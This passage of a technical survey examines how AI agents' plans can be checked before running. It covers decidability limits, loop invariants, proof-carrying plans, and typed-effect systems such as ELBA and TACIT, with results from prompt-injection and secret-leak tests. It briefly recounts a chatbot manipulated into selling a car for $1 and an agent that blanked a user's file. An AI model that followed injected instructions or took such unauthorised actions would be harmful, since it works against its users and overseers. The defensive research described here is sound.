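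Each Toolathlon task is a single request and needs only one plan. On these tasks, the cost with Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43. He and colleagues attribute the saving to fewer wasted steps, but the agents may also have attempted less. With Gemini, Soteria's agent wrote 62 files, while the agent without guardrails wrote 281.

Someone also has to produce the rules. He et al. had a model draft them and then checked them by hand against each policy, which took a few hours per benchmark. They can reuse the rules for every task in the same domain.

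### No return to an earlier state

Soteria rejects any plan with a cycle, because its translation into Dafny must process each state after all the states that lead to it. A plan therefore always ends, but it can't return to an earlier state, for example to try another date when a flight search finds nothing. In a conversation, the proposer can repeat some steps by writing a new plan at the next turn.

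The only repetition a plan allows is a *for-each* action, which applies one named action to every item in a list that meets a condition. This is enough for variant (c), paying every unpaid invoice. How a plan handles variant (d), which has a $2,000 budget, depends on whether the planner knows how many invoices there are. For three named invoices, the plan can add up the amounts in a variable and test the total before each payment, and Dafny could prove that the agent stays within budget. For a list of unknown length, the plan would have to leave the choice of invoices to a model, as in SPA, but here the executor would check a promise about their sum at runtime.

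## Loops and recursion: what a checker can still decide

SPA's loops carry nothing from one pass to the next, and Soteria doesn't let a plan return to an earlier state. So for a list of unknown length, neither system can express variant (d), which pays invoices until a $2,000 budget runs out, unless a model or a tool does the sum. Whether this restriction is worthwhile depends on what a checker would lose if the language allowed more. A question about plans is *decidable* if some program answers it correctly for every plan in the language and always finishes. As a language gains branches and loops, some questions stay decidable but take much more computation to answer, and others become undecidable.

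### From one path to a billion

A plan without branches has one path, so a checker can test types, order and information flow in a single pass. A plan with n two-way choices in a row can have up to 2ⁿ paths, which is more than a billion for thirty choices. The number is still finite, so a checker that can decide a property for one path can in principle decide it for the whole plan.

Practical checkers avoid checking paths one by one. Agentproof merges paths that reach the same point in the same state, which is fast but ignores the conditions on the branches. Soteria keeps the conditions and gives a prover one large formula, which leaves the hard computation to the prover. Even if every condition is a true-or-false fact, deciding whether any path reaches a given step is *NP-complete*, which means no known method is fast in every case.

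A prover can also fail on a plan with no loops. Suppose three tools each return a whole number, and a guard tests whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Soteria's checker would have to determine whether any values satisfy it. Mathematicians found the first solution only in 2019, and each of its three numbers has 17 digits. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Guards that only add, subtract, compare and multiply by constants don't have this problem, because that part of arithmetic is decidable, and the five invoice variants need only those operations.

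Guards that use "for every" and "there is" can cause similar problems. For example, "Every supplier has an invoice that some manager approved" covers an unknown number of suppliers, invoices and managers. No program can decide, for all formulas of this kind, whether some situation satisfies them. Provers can still handle many of these formulas, but when a prover stops without an answer, a sound checker has to reject the plan.

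### Loops that count their passes

A loop over a list makes one pass for each item, so it ends if the list is finite and the loop can't lengthen it. *Representation and Synthesis of C++ Programs for Generalized Planning* (2022) ensures that loops counting through a fixed range also end, by forbidding a loop's body to change that loop's counter. The running time of nested loops then grows with the product of their ranges, so three nested loops, each over the same 200 invoices, can make up to 8 million passes.

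These ranges are fixed before the plan starts. Much more can happen if one loop computes how often the next one runs. Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a tiny language, LOOP, in which this is possible. Its variables hold whole numbers from zero upwards. A program can copy a variable, add 1 to it, set it to zero, or repeat some instructions X times. This program doubles X:

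```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

A loop that runs X times stops even if its body changes X, because LOOP fixes the number of passes on entry. Every LOOP program stops for the same reason. The language can still express addition, multiplication, finding the xth prime and nearly every other calculation that people use.

Meyer and Ritchie also derived a limit on the running time from the program's text. For a program of k instructions with loops nested n deep, the limit comes from applying a function fₙ k times to the largest input, where

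f₁(x) = 2x, f₂(x) = 2ˣ, f₃(x) = 2^2^…^2 (a tower of x twos)

for x of at least 1. The third function already gives 65,536 for x = 4, and a number with 19,729 digits for x = 5. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program that really needed f₇ might as well contain an infinite loop. So a proof that a plan eventually stops is worth little without a reasonable limit on when.

### Why stopping doesn't settle everything else

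Every LOOP program stops, but a checker can't decide everything about what it does. For example, it can't always decide whether two programs are *equivalent*, meaning that they give the same result for every input. A company might want to know this when comparing a model's plan with an approved procedure. According to *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (Tsichritzis, 1970), equivalence is undecidable for LOOP programs with loops nested two deep, but decidable for those without nesting. *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence* (Hunt, Constable and Sahni, 1980) shows that the unnested case is NP-complete.

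What a checker can decide also depends on the language's instructions. Beck (1975) found that equivalence between programs with unnested loops stays decidable if the language gains an instruction that subtracts 1, but not if it also gains one that adds two variables. Meyer and Ritchie proved that, for programs with loops nested three or more deep, no algorithm can always decide whether a program runs within the time limit for programs with one less level of nesting.

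No general method can decide whether two nested LOOP programs are equivalent, even though such programs always stop. Given any program Q in a full programming language, we can write a nested LOOP program that reads a number t, simulates Q for t steps, and returns 1 if Q has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Q never finishes if and only if this program is equivalent to one that always returns 0. A general method for deciding equivalence would therefore also decide whether Q finishes, which is impossible.

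If the program makes a forbidden payment instead of returning 1, the same argument shows that no checker can always decide whether a plan in such a language will ever make a forbidden payment. The construction needs variables that carry numbers from one pass to the next, so it doesn't apply to SPA.

### Unbounded loops and recursion

A *while* loop repeats as long as a condition holds, and the number of passes is not fixed in advance. In *recursion*, a procedure calls itself. A language that has either one, and variables that can hold numbers of any size, can express every possible computation.

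Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the *halting problem* is undecidable for such languages. No program can take an arbitrary program P and an input x and always correctly determine, in finite time, whether P stops on x. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when H had determined that it doesn't, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

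*Rice's theorem* extends this to almost every property of the function a program computes, meaning the inputs on which the program stops and what it returns for each. If at least one program's function has a property and at least one other's lacks it, no program can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a plan's text. A checker can easily find out whether a plan contains a call to the deletion tool, but it can't always determine whether the plan ever makes that call, because the plan might first run some program Q and delete the invoices only if Q finishes.

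These theorems rule out a checker that is right about every plan, but they allow one that is right about most plans and rejects the rest. Meyer and Ritchie begin their paper by warning against reading too much into undecidability. Many recursive plans are easy to check. For example, a plan that searches a folder and then calls itself on each subfolder must end if there are finitely many folders and no shortcut leads back to a folder above.

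Even when everything is finite, loops can make checking slow. Forty true-or-false facts have about a trillion combinations, and a short plan with a loop can step through all of them before it reaches its goal. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* proves that evaluating such plans is PSPACE-complete. A checker needs only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time.

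The following table assumes guards with simple arithmetic. For loops, the last two columns describe programs built from LOOP's instructions.

| Construct | Does the plan stop? | Can calls or data take a forbidden route, if every branch counts as possible? | Do exact facts about amounts hold? | Is it equivalent to another plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Always | Decidable in one pass | Decidable | Decidable |
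| n two-way branches | Always | Decidable, usually fast | Decidable, with up to 2ⁿ paths | Decidable, with up to 2ⁿ paths |
| Counted loops without nesting | Always | Decidable, usually fast | Decidable | Decidable, NP-complete |
| Nested counted loops | Always, perhaps after an astronomical time | Decidable, usually fast | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Unbounded loops or recursion | Undecidable | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

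The middle column stays decidable all the way down because it ignores the values of variables, as Agentproof's search does.

### Loops that only count up or down

Some unbounded loops are easy to check even with values included, because each pass changes a few counts by fixed amounts. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2012), in *Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*, worked out when such plans reach their goal. In one of their examples, two trucks deliver servers and monitors in pairs, and the plan repeats until no servers remain at the starting point. If there are s servers and m monitors, s − ℓ servers and m − ℓ monitors remain after ℓ passes. The plan succeeds if both numbers reach zero together, which happens exactly when s = m.

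The same reasoning works for any loop that consists of a single cycle. If R₀ lists the counts at the start and Δ lists the changes made by one pass, the counts after ℓ passes are

R_ℓ = R₀ + ℓΔ

The counts change by the same amount on each pass, so if the conditions for staying in the loop hold on the first and last passes, they hold on every pass in between. A checker can write these conditions down in time proportional to the length of the loop body, however many times the loop runs.

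Plans of this kind are *counter machines* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein call them abacus programs). A counter machine can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, and test whether it is zero. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, so by the halting problem, no checker can decide for every counter machine whether it halts. Whether a checker can handle a particular machine depends on the shape of its loops.

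A loop with branches can still be checked if every route through it passes one common point, and if no counter rises over a full pass on one route but falls on another. When the counters alone determine the branches, a run that leaves a route never returns to it. A checker can therefore calculate the final counts by handling each route at most once, however large the counts are. But Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein show that if a counter may rise on one route and fall on another, a single loop of this shape can simulate any counter machine.

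A plan might loop through unpaid invoices and pay, reject or archive each one. Each action reduces the number of unpaid invoices, so a checker can easily show that the loop ends. If rejecting an invoice can produce two corrected ones, the number can rise, and the checker can no longer use it to show that the loop ends.

When a branch depends on something the agent learns during the run, such as whether a server is too heavy to lift by hand, the conditions still guarantee success but may be stricter than necessary. Srivastava and colleagues' *Tractability of Planning with Loops* (2015) later showed when a checker can verify plans whose actions have uncertain results, and applied its techniques to a robot that does laundry.

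The 2012 method leaves out loops that repeat one action until it succeeds, so it can't handle an agent that keeps retrying a failed payment. It doesn't apply to variant (d) either, because each invoice changes the running total by a different amount.

### When searching a few passes is not enough

The solver that Ramani and colleagues used can search for violations on paths up to a chosen length k, a technique called *bounded model checking*. For a plan without loops, this gives a complete answer once k reaches the length of the longest path. If the plan has a loop, a search that finds no violation up to length k does not rule out one at length k + 1.

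*Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops* (Finkbeiner, Seidl and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a system for reviewing conference papers, in which the agents are human reviewers. A reviewer who declares a conflict of interest with a paper must learn nothing about its reviews. Ann has declared a conflict with paper 1, which Bob reviews, and both of them review paper 2. In the discussion phase, which is a loop, the reviewers of each paper read one another's reviews and may then revise their own.

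1. On the first pass, Ann reads Bob's original review of paper 2.
2. Bob then pastes his review of paper 1 into his review of paper 2.
3. On the second pass, Ann reads the pasted text.

A search that covers only one iteration of the loop finds no leak. Searching two iterations would find the leak in this case, but a secret can also move along a chain of people, one person per iteration, so longer chains require more iterations. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that if any number of people may share what they have seen, no program can decide for every workflow with loops whether a leak is possible. For workflows without loops, the question is decidable even if any number of people may share.

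Checking for leaks in systems with loops becomes decidable again if the number of people who might pass on secrets has a fixed limit. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that a small, finite system is then enough to expose any leak, so a checker can search it completely, however many times the loops run. In the conference system, if one person might pass on secrets, four reviewers, two papers and two reviews are enough. The search took 92 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 2.5 seconds when nobody passes anything on.

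This result also requires that guards not use "for every" or "there is", and that each update mention all the people and objects its rule ranges over. Without these restrictions, the problem is undecidable again.

Groups of AI agents that pass free text round a loop, like those in Waites's letter-writing workflow, can leak information in the same way.

### Capping the loop

The simplest way to make a loop checkable is to limit the number of passes. If a language requires every loop to declare a maximum and a plan declares 50, the checker can replace the loop with 50 copies of its body, each with an exit. The result has no loop, so Soteria's method would work on it.

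Unrolling a loop capped at 50 iterations gives the prover a formula about 50 times as long. Caps multiply when loops are nested, so three nested loops capped at 50 need 125,000 copies of the innermost body. The agent also can't pay a 51st invoice, and the plan has to specify what happens when it reaches the cap. This limit seems a small loss for most office tasks, because an agent about to make hundreds of payments should probably ask the user first.

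### Approximating the loop

A checker can instead leave the loop alone and keep track of less information. The flow checks in SPA do this with labels, and type checkers do it by following the kind of each value instead of the value itself. To see the cost, take variant (d) written as a loop:

```
spent = 0
while an unpaid invoice remains:
    inv = next unpaid invoice
    if spent + inv.amount > 2000: stop
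    pay(inv.account, inv.amount)
    spent = spent + inv.amount
```

Suppose a checker records only the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. On the first pass, *spent* is 0, so the test allows an amount of up to $2,000, and *spent* ends the pass between $0 and $2,000. On the second pass, *spent* and the amount could each be as high as $2,000. The test prevents both from being that high at once, but two separate ranges can't represent that constraint, so the checker calculates a maximum total of $4,000. Further passes don't change this result, so the checker rejects the plan even though it could never overspend.

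A small change to the plan avoids this false rejection. The revised plan first stores the sum in a variable called *total*, stops if *total* exceeds $2,000, and otherwise pays and sets *spent* to *total*. The test now applies directly to the value that becomes the new *spent*, so the same checker finds a maximum of $2,000 and accepts the plan. This is a reason to tell the proposer why its plan failed, since an equivalent plan may pass.

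A checker that also records simple inequalities between variables would accept the original version, but it takes longer to run and will still falsely reject other plans. The theorems above imply that some false rejections will always remain in a full programming language.

### Proving that the budget holds

The proposer can also supply the missing idea itself. A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. For variant (d), a suitable invariant is

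*spent* equals the total paid so far, and *spent* ≤ 2000

The checker has to confirm three things:

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** The agent has paid nothing, *spent* is 0, and 0 ≤ 2000.
2. **Each pass preserves it.** Suppose the invariant holds and the next invoice is for an amount a. The agent pays only if *spent* + a ≤ 2000. After the payment, both the total paid and the new value of *spent* are larger by a, so they are still equal and still at most 2,000. If the agent doesn't pay, nothing changes.
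3. **The invariant implies the rule.** If *spent* equals the total paid and is at most 2,000, the agent has paid no more than $2,000.

Given invoices of $900, $800 and $450, the agent pays the first two, for a total of $1,700. It then stops, because the third would bring the total to $2,150. The proof doesn't depend on the amounts or the number of invoices, so it holds for any list.

Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. Each of the three questions concerns at most one pass through the loop, so the checker doesn't have to reason about repeated passes, and the arithmetic involved is decidable. Finding a good invariant can take ingenuity, and no program can do it for every loop.

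A bad invariant does no harm, because the checker rejects the proof. "*Spent* is at most 1,700" happens to be true for these three invoices, but it fails the second test because a $300 invoice could follow. "*Spent* is at most 5,000" passes the first two tests but fails the third. The proposer also can't weaken the rule itself, because the checker's side supplies it.

The invariant doesn't show that the plan ever stops, since new invoices might keep arriving. For this, the proposer needs a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and can't do so forever. The remaining budget works if every payment is at least one cent. A budget of $2,000 is 200,000 cents, so the loop makes at most 200,000 payments, however many invoices arrive. (Each pass must also finish, including its tool calls.)

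Both proofs assume that the payment tool follows its contract. The agent can pay out more than *spent* records if the bank adds a fee, or if the tool reports a failure for a payment that went through and the agent tries again.

Dafny, which Soteria already uses, accepts loops with invariants. So Soteria could in principle allow plans like this one, if its proposer wrote the invariants as well as the plan.

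### Plans that come with a proof

Meijer's 2025 article proposed checking an agent's plan before running it. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes that the model also submit a proof that the plan is safe. Meijer compares this to Sudoku, where solving a puzzle is hard but checking a completed grid is easy. The model does the harder work of producing the proof, and an independent program checks it. Nobody has to trust the model, because an invalid proof fails the check. If a plan has no acceptable proof, the system discards the plan and asks for another.

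One of Meijer's examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell him a car for $1. In Meijer's version, the company writes rules in a logical language that set a minimum price for each car model, and the AI writes its plan for the deal in the same language. A solver then searches for a sale that the plan would make and the rules forbid. If there is none, the plan may run.

In this example the AI model supplies only the plan, and the solver does the proving. This is convenient, but the solver may still fail to reach an answer when the plan has rich guards and loops. If the model also supplies the proof, the system can check more plans, but submissions become longer and more complicated. Asking the model for invariants is a sensible compromise, because finding them is the hard step and the solver can do the rest.

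AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article based on another of Meijer's talks, traces the idea to *proof-carrying code*, which academic researchers developed in the 1990s. The producer of a program attaches evidence that it is safe, and the recipient checks the evidence before running the program.

The article includes a small example in Lean, prompted by an incident in which Claude Code blanked one of Meijer's source files. Its plan language has three constructions: finish with an answer, read a file and continue, and delete a file and continue. A second definition gives the rules for proving that a plan deletes nothing:

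- A plan that finishes immediately deletes nothing.
- A plan that reads a file deletes nothing if, for *every* possible content of the file, the rest of the plan deletes nothing.

A model can write a plan that deletes the file, but because there is no rule for deletion, no proof for that plan exists and the interpreter won't accept it. A plan that reads the file and reports its length has a short proof. The words "for every possible content" mean that the proof covers whatever the file contains, including text from an attacker.

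Meijer's comparison with Sudoku works better for checking proofs than for finding them, because every solvable Sudoku has a solution, but some safe plans in a full programming language have no proof of safety. If every safe plan had a proof, a program could decide whether any plan is safe by searching through all possible proofs while also running the plan on every input to look for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed. No such program can exist, because it would solve the halting problem. Safe plans without a proof are probably rare in office work.

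Meijer treats trying again with a new plan as practically free, but planning more than doubled the cost of Soteria's airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. A new plan also can't help when the user's request conflicts with the rules. Meijer gives no figures for how often models produce acceptable proofs for ordinary agent tasks.

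## Typed programs: checking effects in general-purpose code

A checker can't always determine whether a plan with unrestricted loops and arithmetic stays within a budget, but it can determine which kinds of action the plan could take. Type systems for general-purpose languages rely on this. The plan is an ordinary program, which may loop, recurse, define functions and do any calculation. The checker restricts only its *effects*, or interactions with the outside world, such as reading a file or paying an invoice.

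Variant (d), which pays invoices until a $2,000 budget runs out, might look like this in Haskell, a language whose types record effects:

```
payUpTo :: Money -> [Invoice] -> PayIO ()
payUpTo left [] = return ()
payUpTo left (inv : rest)
  | amount inv > left = return ()
  | otherwise = do
      pay (payee inv) (amount inv)
      payUpTo (left - amount inv) rest
```

The first line declares the function's type. The function takes the money left and a list of invoices, and it may have only the effects that *PayIO* allows, say reading invoices and paying them. It stops if the list is empty or the next invoice costs too much. Otherwise it pays the invoice, subtracts the amount from the money left and repeats with the rest of the list.

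A simple effect checker works out a set of possible effects for each part of a program and combines the sets:

effect(if c then p else q) = effect(c) ∪ effect(p) ∪ effect(q)

effect(while c do p) = effect(c) ∪ effect(p)

The rule for loops doesn't depend on how many times the loop runs, because adding the same effects again changes nothing. When a function calls itself, the checker assumes that the inner call has the declared type and confirms that the whole body then has that type too, so the declaration works like a very simple loop invariant. The checker therefore needs only one pass over the program's text, however many invoices the program pays.

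By Rice's theorem, no check can give an exact answer for every program. This one therefore assumes that any branch may run, as Agentproof's search does, and it ignores amounts. If the model wrote `left + amount inv` by mistake, the function would have the same type but could overspend.

### Why Python is hard to check

To find a program's effects, a checker has to determine which function each call will run. In Python, the language that models usually write for agents, the code often doesn't show this. The line `getattr(tools, name)(invoice)` calls whichever tool's name is stored in `name`, and that value could come from an email.

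Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, attribute the difficulty of checking Python to dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection. With dynamic typing, a variable can hold a value of any type, so the text `x.send(y)` doesn't show whether x is an email account or a log file. *PyFlow* (2026) notes that Python lacks the kind of type system that answers most such questions in Java or C++. An exception can make a program jump from almost any line to a handler elsewhere, so a checker has many more paths to consider. Exceptions can also leak data, as a failed tool call can in SPA.

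Reflection lets a program look up functions and modules by name as it runs, as the `getattr` line does. *Typify* (2026) describes a tool that infers types in Python programs. In an example from the paper, a program stores the name "os.path" in a variable and then loads the module with that name. The tool can't determine the type of the module or of anything the program gets from it, even though the name appears one line earlier.

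General-purpose analysers for Python therefore miss many calls. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) reports that the analyser PyCG found on average about 70% of the calls in hand-drawn call maps. This may be enough for finding bugs, but a security check fails if it misses a single call to the payment tool. *Typify* adds that most Python code rarely uses the constructions that are difficult to analyse, but this gives little assurance if an attacker may have influenced the code. Static types alone don't solve the problem. *When Static Reachability Says No* cites a study of 31 Java programs in which the analysis found a median of 88% of the calls. Reflection can leave a Java program's call map empty.

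Tallam and Miller recommend replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a small language that has bounded loops, simple conditionals and information-flow labels in its types, and that doesn't let programs pass functions as values. They argue for this language but did not build it. Some of these restrictions seem unnecessary, since two working systems, ELBA and TACIT, both allow unbounded recursion and functions as values.

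### ELBA: a type as the specification

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, present ELBA, a Haskell library with a function called `agent`. A developer gives this function a prompt and a list of definitions that the model may use. The surrounding program determines what type of result it needs, and this type is the specification. When execution reaches the call, three things happen:

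1. The model writes a Haskell program for the task.
2. The type checker compares the program with the required type. If they don't match, the model receives the error message and tries again.
3. If they match, an interpreter runs the program.

Haskell is a *pure* language, so a function can't have an effect unless its type shows it. The type `Int` describes a whole number that a program calculates without effects, while `IO Int` describes a program that may read files or use the network before it returns a whole number. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a calculator open to the public. A user asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model may write a program that does both, but deletion has an `IO` type and the calculator must return a plain `Int`, so the checker rejects the program before it runs.

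Most agents need some effects, and `IO` allows nearly all of them. A developer can define an effect type in between. Zhou and colleagues do this for an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In simplified form, its library contains three functions:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
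appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The first operation searches DBLP and returns the identifiers of matching papers. The second fetches the entry for one paper, and the third writes an entry to the bibliography file. The agent's program must have the type `BibIO ()`.

A model can't use a `BibIO` program to write an invented citation directly to the file, because Haskell's ordinary file-writing function has an `IO` type rather than a `BibIO` type. The program also can't pass an invented entry to `appendToBibFile`, which accepts only a `Trusted Bib`. The *constructor*, the operation that makes a `Trusted Bib`, is hidden inside the library, so the program can get one only by fetching it from DBLP. Between fetching and writing, the program can sort the entries by year, filter them by conference or pick the earliest.

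A tool that fetches an entry and writes it in one step would give the same protection without types. But the model would then have to read the entries itself to find the earliest of fifty papers, while an ELBA program can compare the dates in one line.

Zhou and colleagues ran 100 bibliography tasks with Claude Sonnet 5. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. The ordinary agent also used about four times as many model calls and 65 times as many input tokens as ELBA. Since the ordinary agent was already right 98% of the time, the gain in accuracy is small, and certainty about the source is probably more valuable. The types don't ensure that a cited paper is relevant, and the test didn't measure relevance.

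### The invoice task with a hidden constructor

The same technique works for payments. If the payment tool requires a value of type `Payee`, and a program can get one only from the user's payee list, variants (a) to (d) pass the type check. Variant (e) fails because the account number printed on an invoice is ordinary text.

The developer could add a function, `findPayee`, that takes an account number and returns the matching `Payee` if there is one. A program could then pay an invoice into the account printed on it, provided that account is on the list. SPA's checker rejects every plan of this kind, but here the developer can allow it. `findPayee` serves as an endorsement with a built-in test.

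Unlike SPA's labels, these types don't record what influenced a program's decision to act. Variant (b), which pays an invoice only if it is under $500, passes even if the program takes the amount from the supplier's document. The type `Payee` shows only where the account number came from.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agent calls to a language doesn't weaken what its type system guarantees. Let traces(e) be the set of possible sequences of visible tool calls that program e can make. A type t enforces a property P if, for every program e,

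e has type t ⟹ P(traces(e))

Their theorem states that if this is true of every program in the original language, it is also true of every program that contains agent calls.

The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the reply's type and runs the reply if it passes. The result is an ordinary program that makes the same tool calls, so the existing guarantee applies to it. The proof replaces any agent calls in a reply in the same way. This process ends because each call limits how deeply further calls can nest.

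The theorem holds only if the language enforces the property. Standard Haskell has a few loopholes, such as a function that gives an effect the type of a pure calculation, but a restricted version called Safe Haskell removes them. All generated code must also pass the check before it runs. The rest of the agent, including its retry code, must be in Haskell too, because the guarantee doesn't cover a script outside the type system that can write to the bibliography file.

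The developer's library must also be correct. If `dblpFetchBib` contacts the wrong website, the type checker will still accept programs that use it. The theorem therefore reduces checking that a model's code is safe to checking that a fixed library is safe. People can review that library once.

### What ELBA checks during execution

Some rules depend on values that exist only at runtime, so two of ELBA's three example libraries combine types with runtime checks.

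The file library represents each permitted location as a value of type `Path`. A `Path` is a *permission object* (known in security as a capability), an unforgeable value that allows a program holding it to perform an action. The function that reads files requires a `Path`, so a program can't open a file just by giving its name as plain text. The program can narrow a `Path` for a folder to one file inside it. When it does, the library follows any shortcuts and stops the program if the file is actually outside the folder.

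For information flow, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO keeps one *current label* for the whole computation. In the notation used for SPA, each read changes it to

L_now ⊔ label(source)

and the program may write to a destination only if L_now is no more secret and no less trusted than the destination allows. If a program downloads a page from an unknown website and then tries to write to a destination that requires the user's level of trust, LIO stops it with an error.

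A single label is coarser than SPA's method, which labels each value separately. A program that reads a supplier's document just to copy the reference line can't then make a payment that requires trusted data, even if the amount and the account come from the user's register. But the single label covers implicit flows, since a program can't branch on a labelled value without first reading it, which changes the label.

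A program can avoid the problem by reading the document in a separate computation with its own label. The result comes back sealed, so the main program's label doesn't change. The main program can't read the sealed value, but it can pass it to a tool that accepts one. A model can also run inside the separate computation and, unlike SPA's quarantined model, may use tools that the computation's label allows.

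| Library | Established by the type check | Checked during execution |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliography | Every entry in the file came from DBLP | Nothing further for this rule |
| Files | The program opens no file without a `Path` | Whether the file is inside the permitted folder |
| Information flow | Every effect goes through LIO | Whether the current label allows the effect |

A program can pass the type check and still stop halfway. ELBA lets the model retry only after a type error, before the program has taken any action.

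### ELBA's adversarial test

Zhou and colleagues tested the information-flow policies on AgentDojo's Slack suite, which pairs each of 21 user tasks with each of five attacker goals. Four recent models resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks even without policies, so those attacks couldn't show whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues then modified ELBA to simulate a model that already follows injected instructions, and ran the 105 pairs seven times.

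| Model | Injections resisted, of 735: without / with policies | Tasks completed, of 735: without / with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 / 735 | 523 / 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 / 735 | 557 / 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 / 735 | 558 / 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 / 735 | 494 / 294 |

The perfect scores follow from the design, because LIO enforces the policies whatever the model does. The scores include 29 runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found that the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which the policies allow.

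The policies reduced task completion by 23 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. Almost none of this loss came from difficulty writing Haskell. In AgentDojo runs, the models averaged 0.13 retries per run, and only seven of 2,688 runs ended because the model ran out of retries. As with SPA, the policy caused most of the loss, even though ELBA's language is far more expressive.

In the same paper, ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies and about 15% more without them, but it took about three times as long.

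### TACIT: permission objects in types

An effect type such as `BibIO` shows which kinds of effect a program may have, but it doesn't show which particular file or connection a function uses. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, present TACIT, which records this with *capture checking*, an experimental feature of the language Scala 3. The type of each value lists the permission objects it can use. For example, a function that writes text to the file `report` has the type

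String ->{report} Unit

where `Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest. A function with the type `String -> Int`, with no list after the arrow, is pure and can't use any permission object.

TACIT relies on this distinction to protect secrets. When an agent's program reads a file from a folder that the user has marked as secret, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The main way to work on the text is to give the wrapper's `map` operation a function, and `map` accepts only pure functions:

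```
secret.map(text => text.length)          // accepted
secret.map(text => report.write(text))   // rejected
```

The first line calculates the length of the text, and the result is also `Classified`. The second line would copy the secret into the file, so the compiler rejects it. If the program prints a `Classified` value, the model receives asterisks and the user sees the real text on a separate channel. The program can also send the text to a second model that the user trusts, perhaps one on the user's own computer, and the answer is also `Classified`.

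The wrapper also blocks implicit flows. Suppose an invoice is `Classified` and paying requires a permission object. A program can calculate whether the total is under $500, but the answer stays in the wrapper, and a pure function can't make the payment. So the program can't carry out variant (b) with this invoice, but it can show the user whether the total is under the limit.

Types also limit how long a permission lasts. For example, a program might request access to a folder for one block of code, then return a function that reads a file in the folder after the block ends. The function's type would have to list the folder's permission object, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

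Listing permission objects in types also keeps the check fast, because the compiler can check each function separately. Checking a typical program takes less than a second. Without these lists, a checker for a language that allows functions as values must work out which functions each call could run. Odersky and colleagues point out that precise versions of this analysis can take exponential time.

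### Safe mode

Full Scala has features that would defeat this scheme. For example, a *type cast* makes the compiler treat a value as having a different type, so a model could use one to present the file-writing function as pure. The documentation for Scala's *Safe Mode* describes such features as essential escape hatches in some situations, but unsuitable for agent-written code that nobody reviews.

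TACIT compiles the agent's programs in safe mode, which forbids unchecked casts, reflection, and annotations that switch off checks. A program may use library code only if that code is safe or its author has marked it as safe. The compiler doesn't verify these markings, so if an author mistakenly marks unsafe code as safe, an effect could get past the checks.

Exceptions are still a problem. Safe mode allows them because errors such as division by zero or running out of memory can occur almost anywhere. TACIT catches them at runtime and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap as `Classified`. In *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) found that Scala's own type for caught exceptions wrongly described the stored result as pure, although the result could throw the exception again later. They corrected this by sorting permission objects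 into categories, so that the type can keep those that concern exceptions and drop the rest. They also gave a computer-checked proof that a core version of the corrected system is safe, but safe mode as a whole does not yet have a comparable proof.

### Leaks and task performance in TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built a test around a software project with a folder of secret keys and documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injections each and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

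| Model | Secure trials: without / with `Classified` | Useful answers on ordinary tasks: without / with `Classified` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% / 100% | 83.3% / 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91.6% / 100% | 88.3% / 90.0% |

Most of the leaks came from the 11 direct requests, and MiniMax revealed secrets in eight of them. The rise in Claude's useful answers is probably not a general benefit of types. Odersky and colleagues suggest that without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. The test also kept all its secrets in the marked folder, and TACIT wouldn't protect a password left in an ordinary file.

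Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-Bench and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, to see whether writing typed programs makes agents less capable.

| Model | Airline: tool calls / TACIT | Retail: tool calls / TACIT | SWE-bench Lite: tool calls / TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% / 45.2% | 53.3% / 57.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% / 61.0% | 75.1% / 77.5% | 43.3% / 41.7% |
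| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% / 58.6% | 74.6% / 75.5% | not tested |

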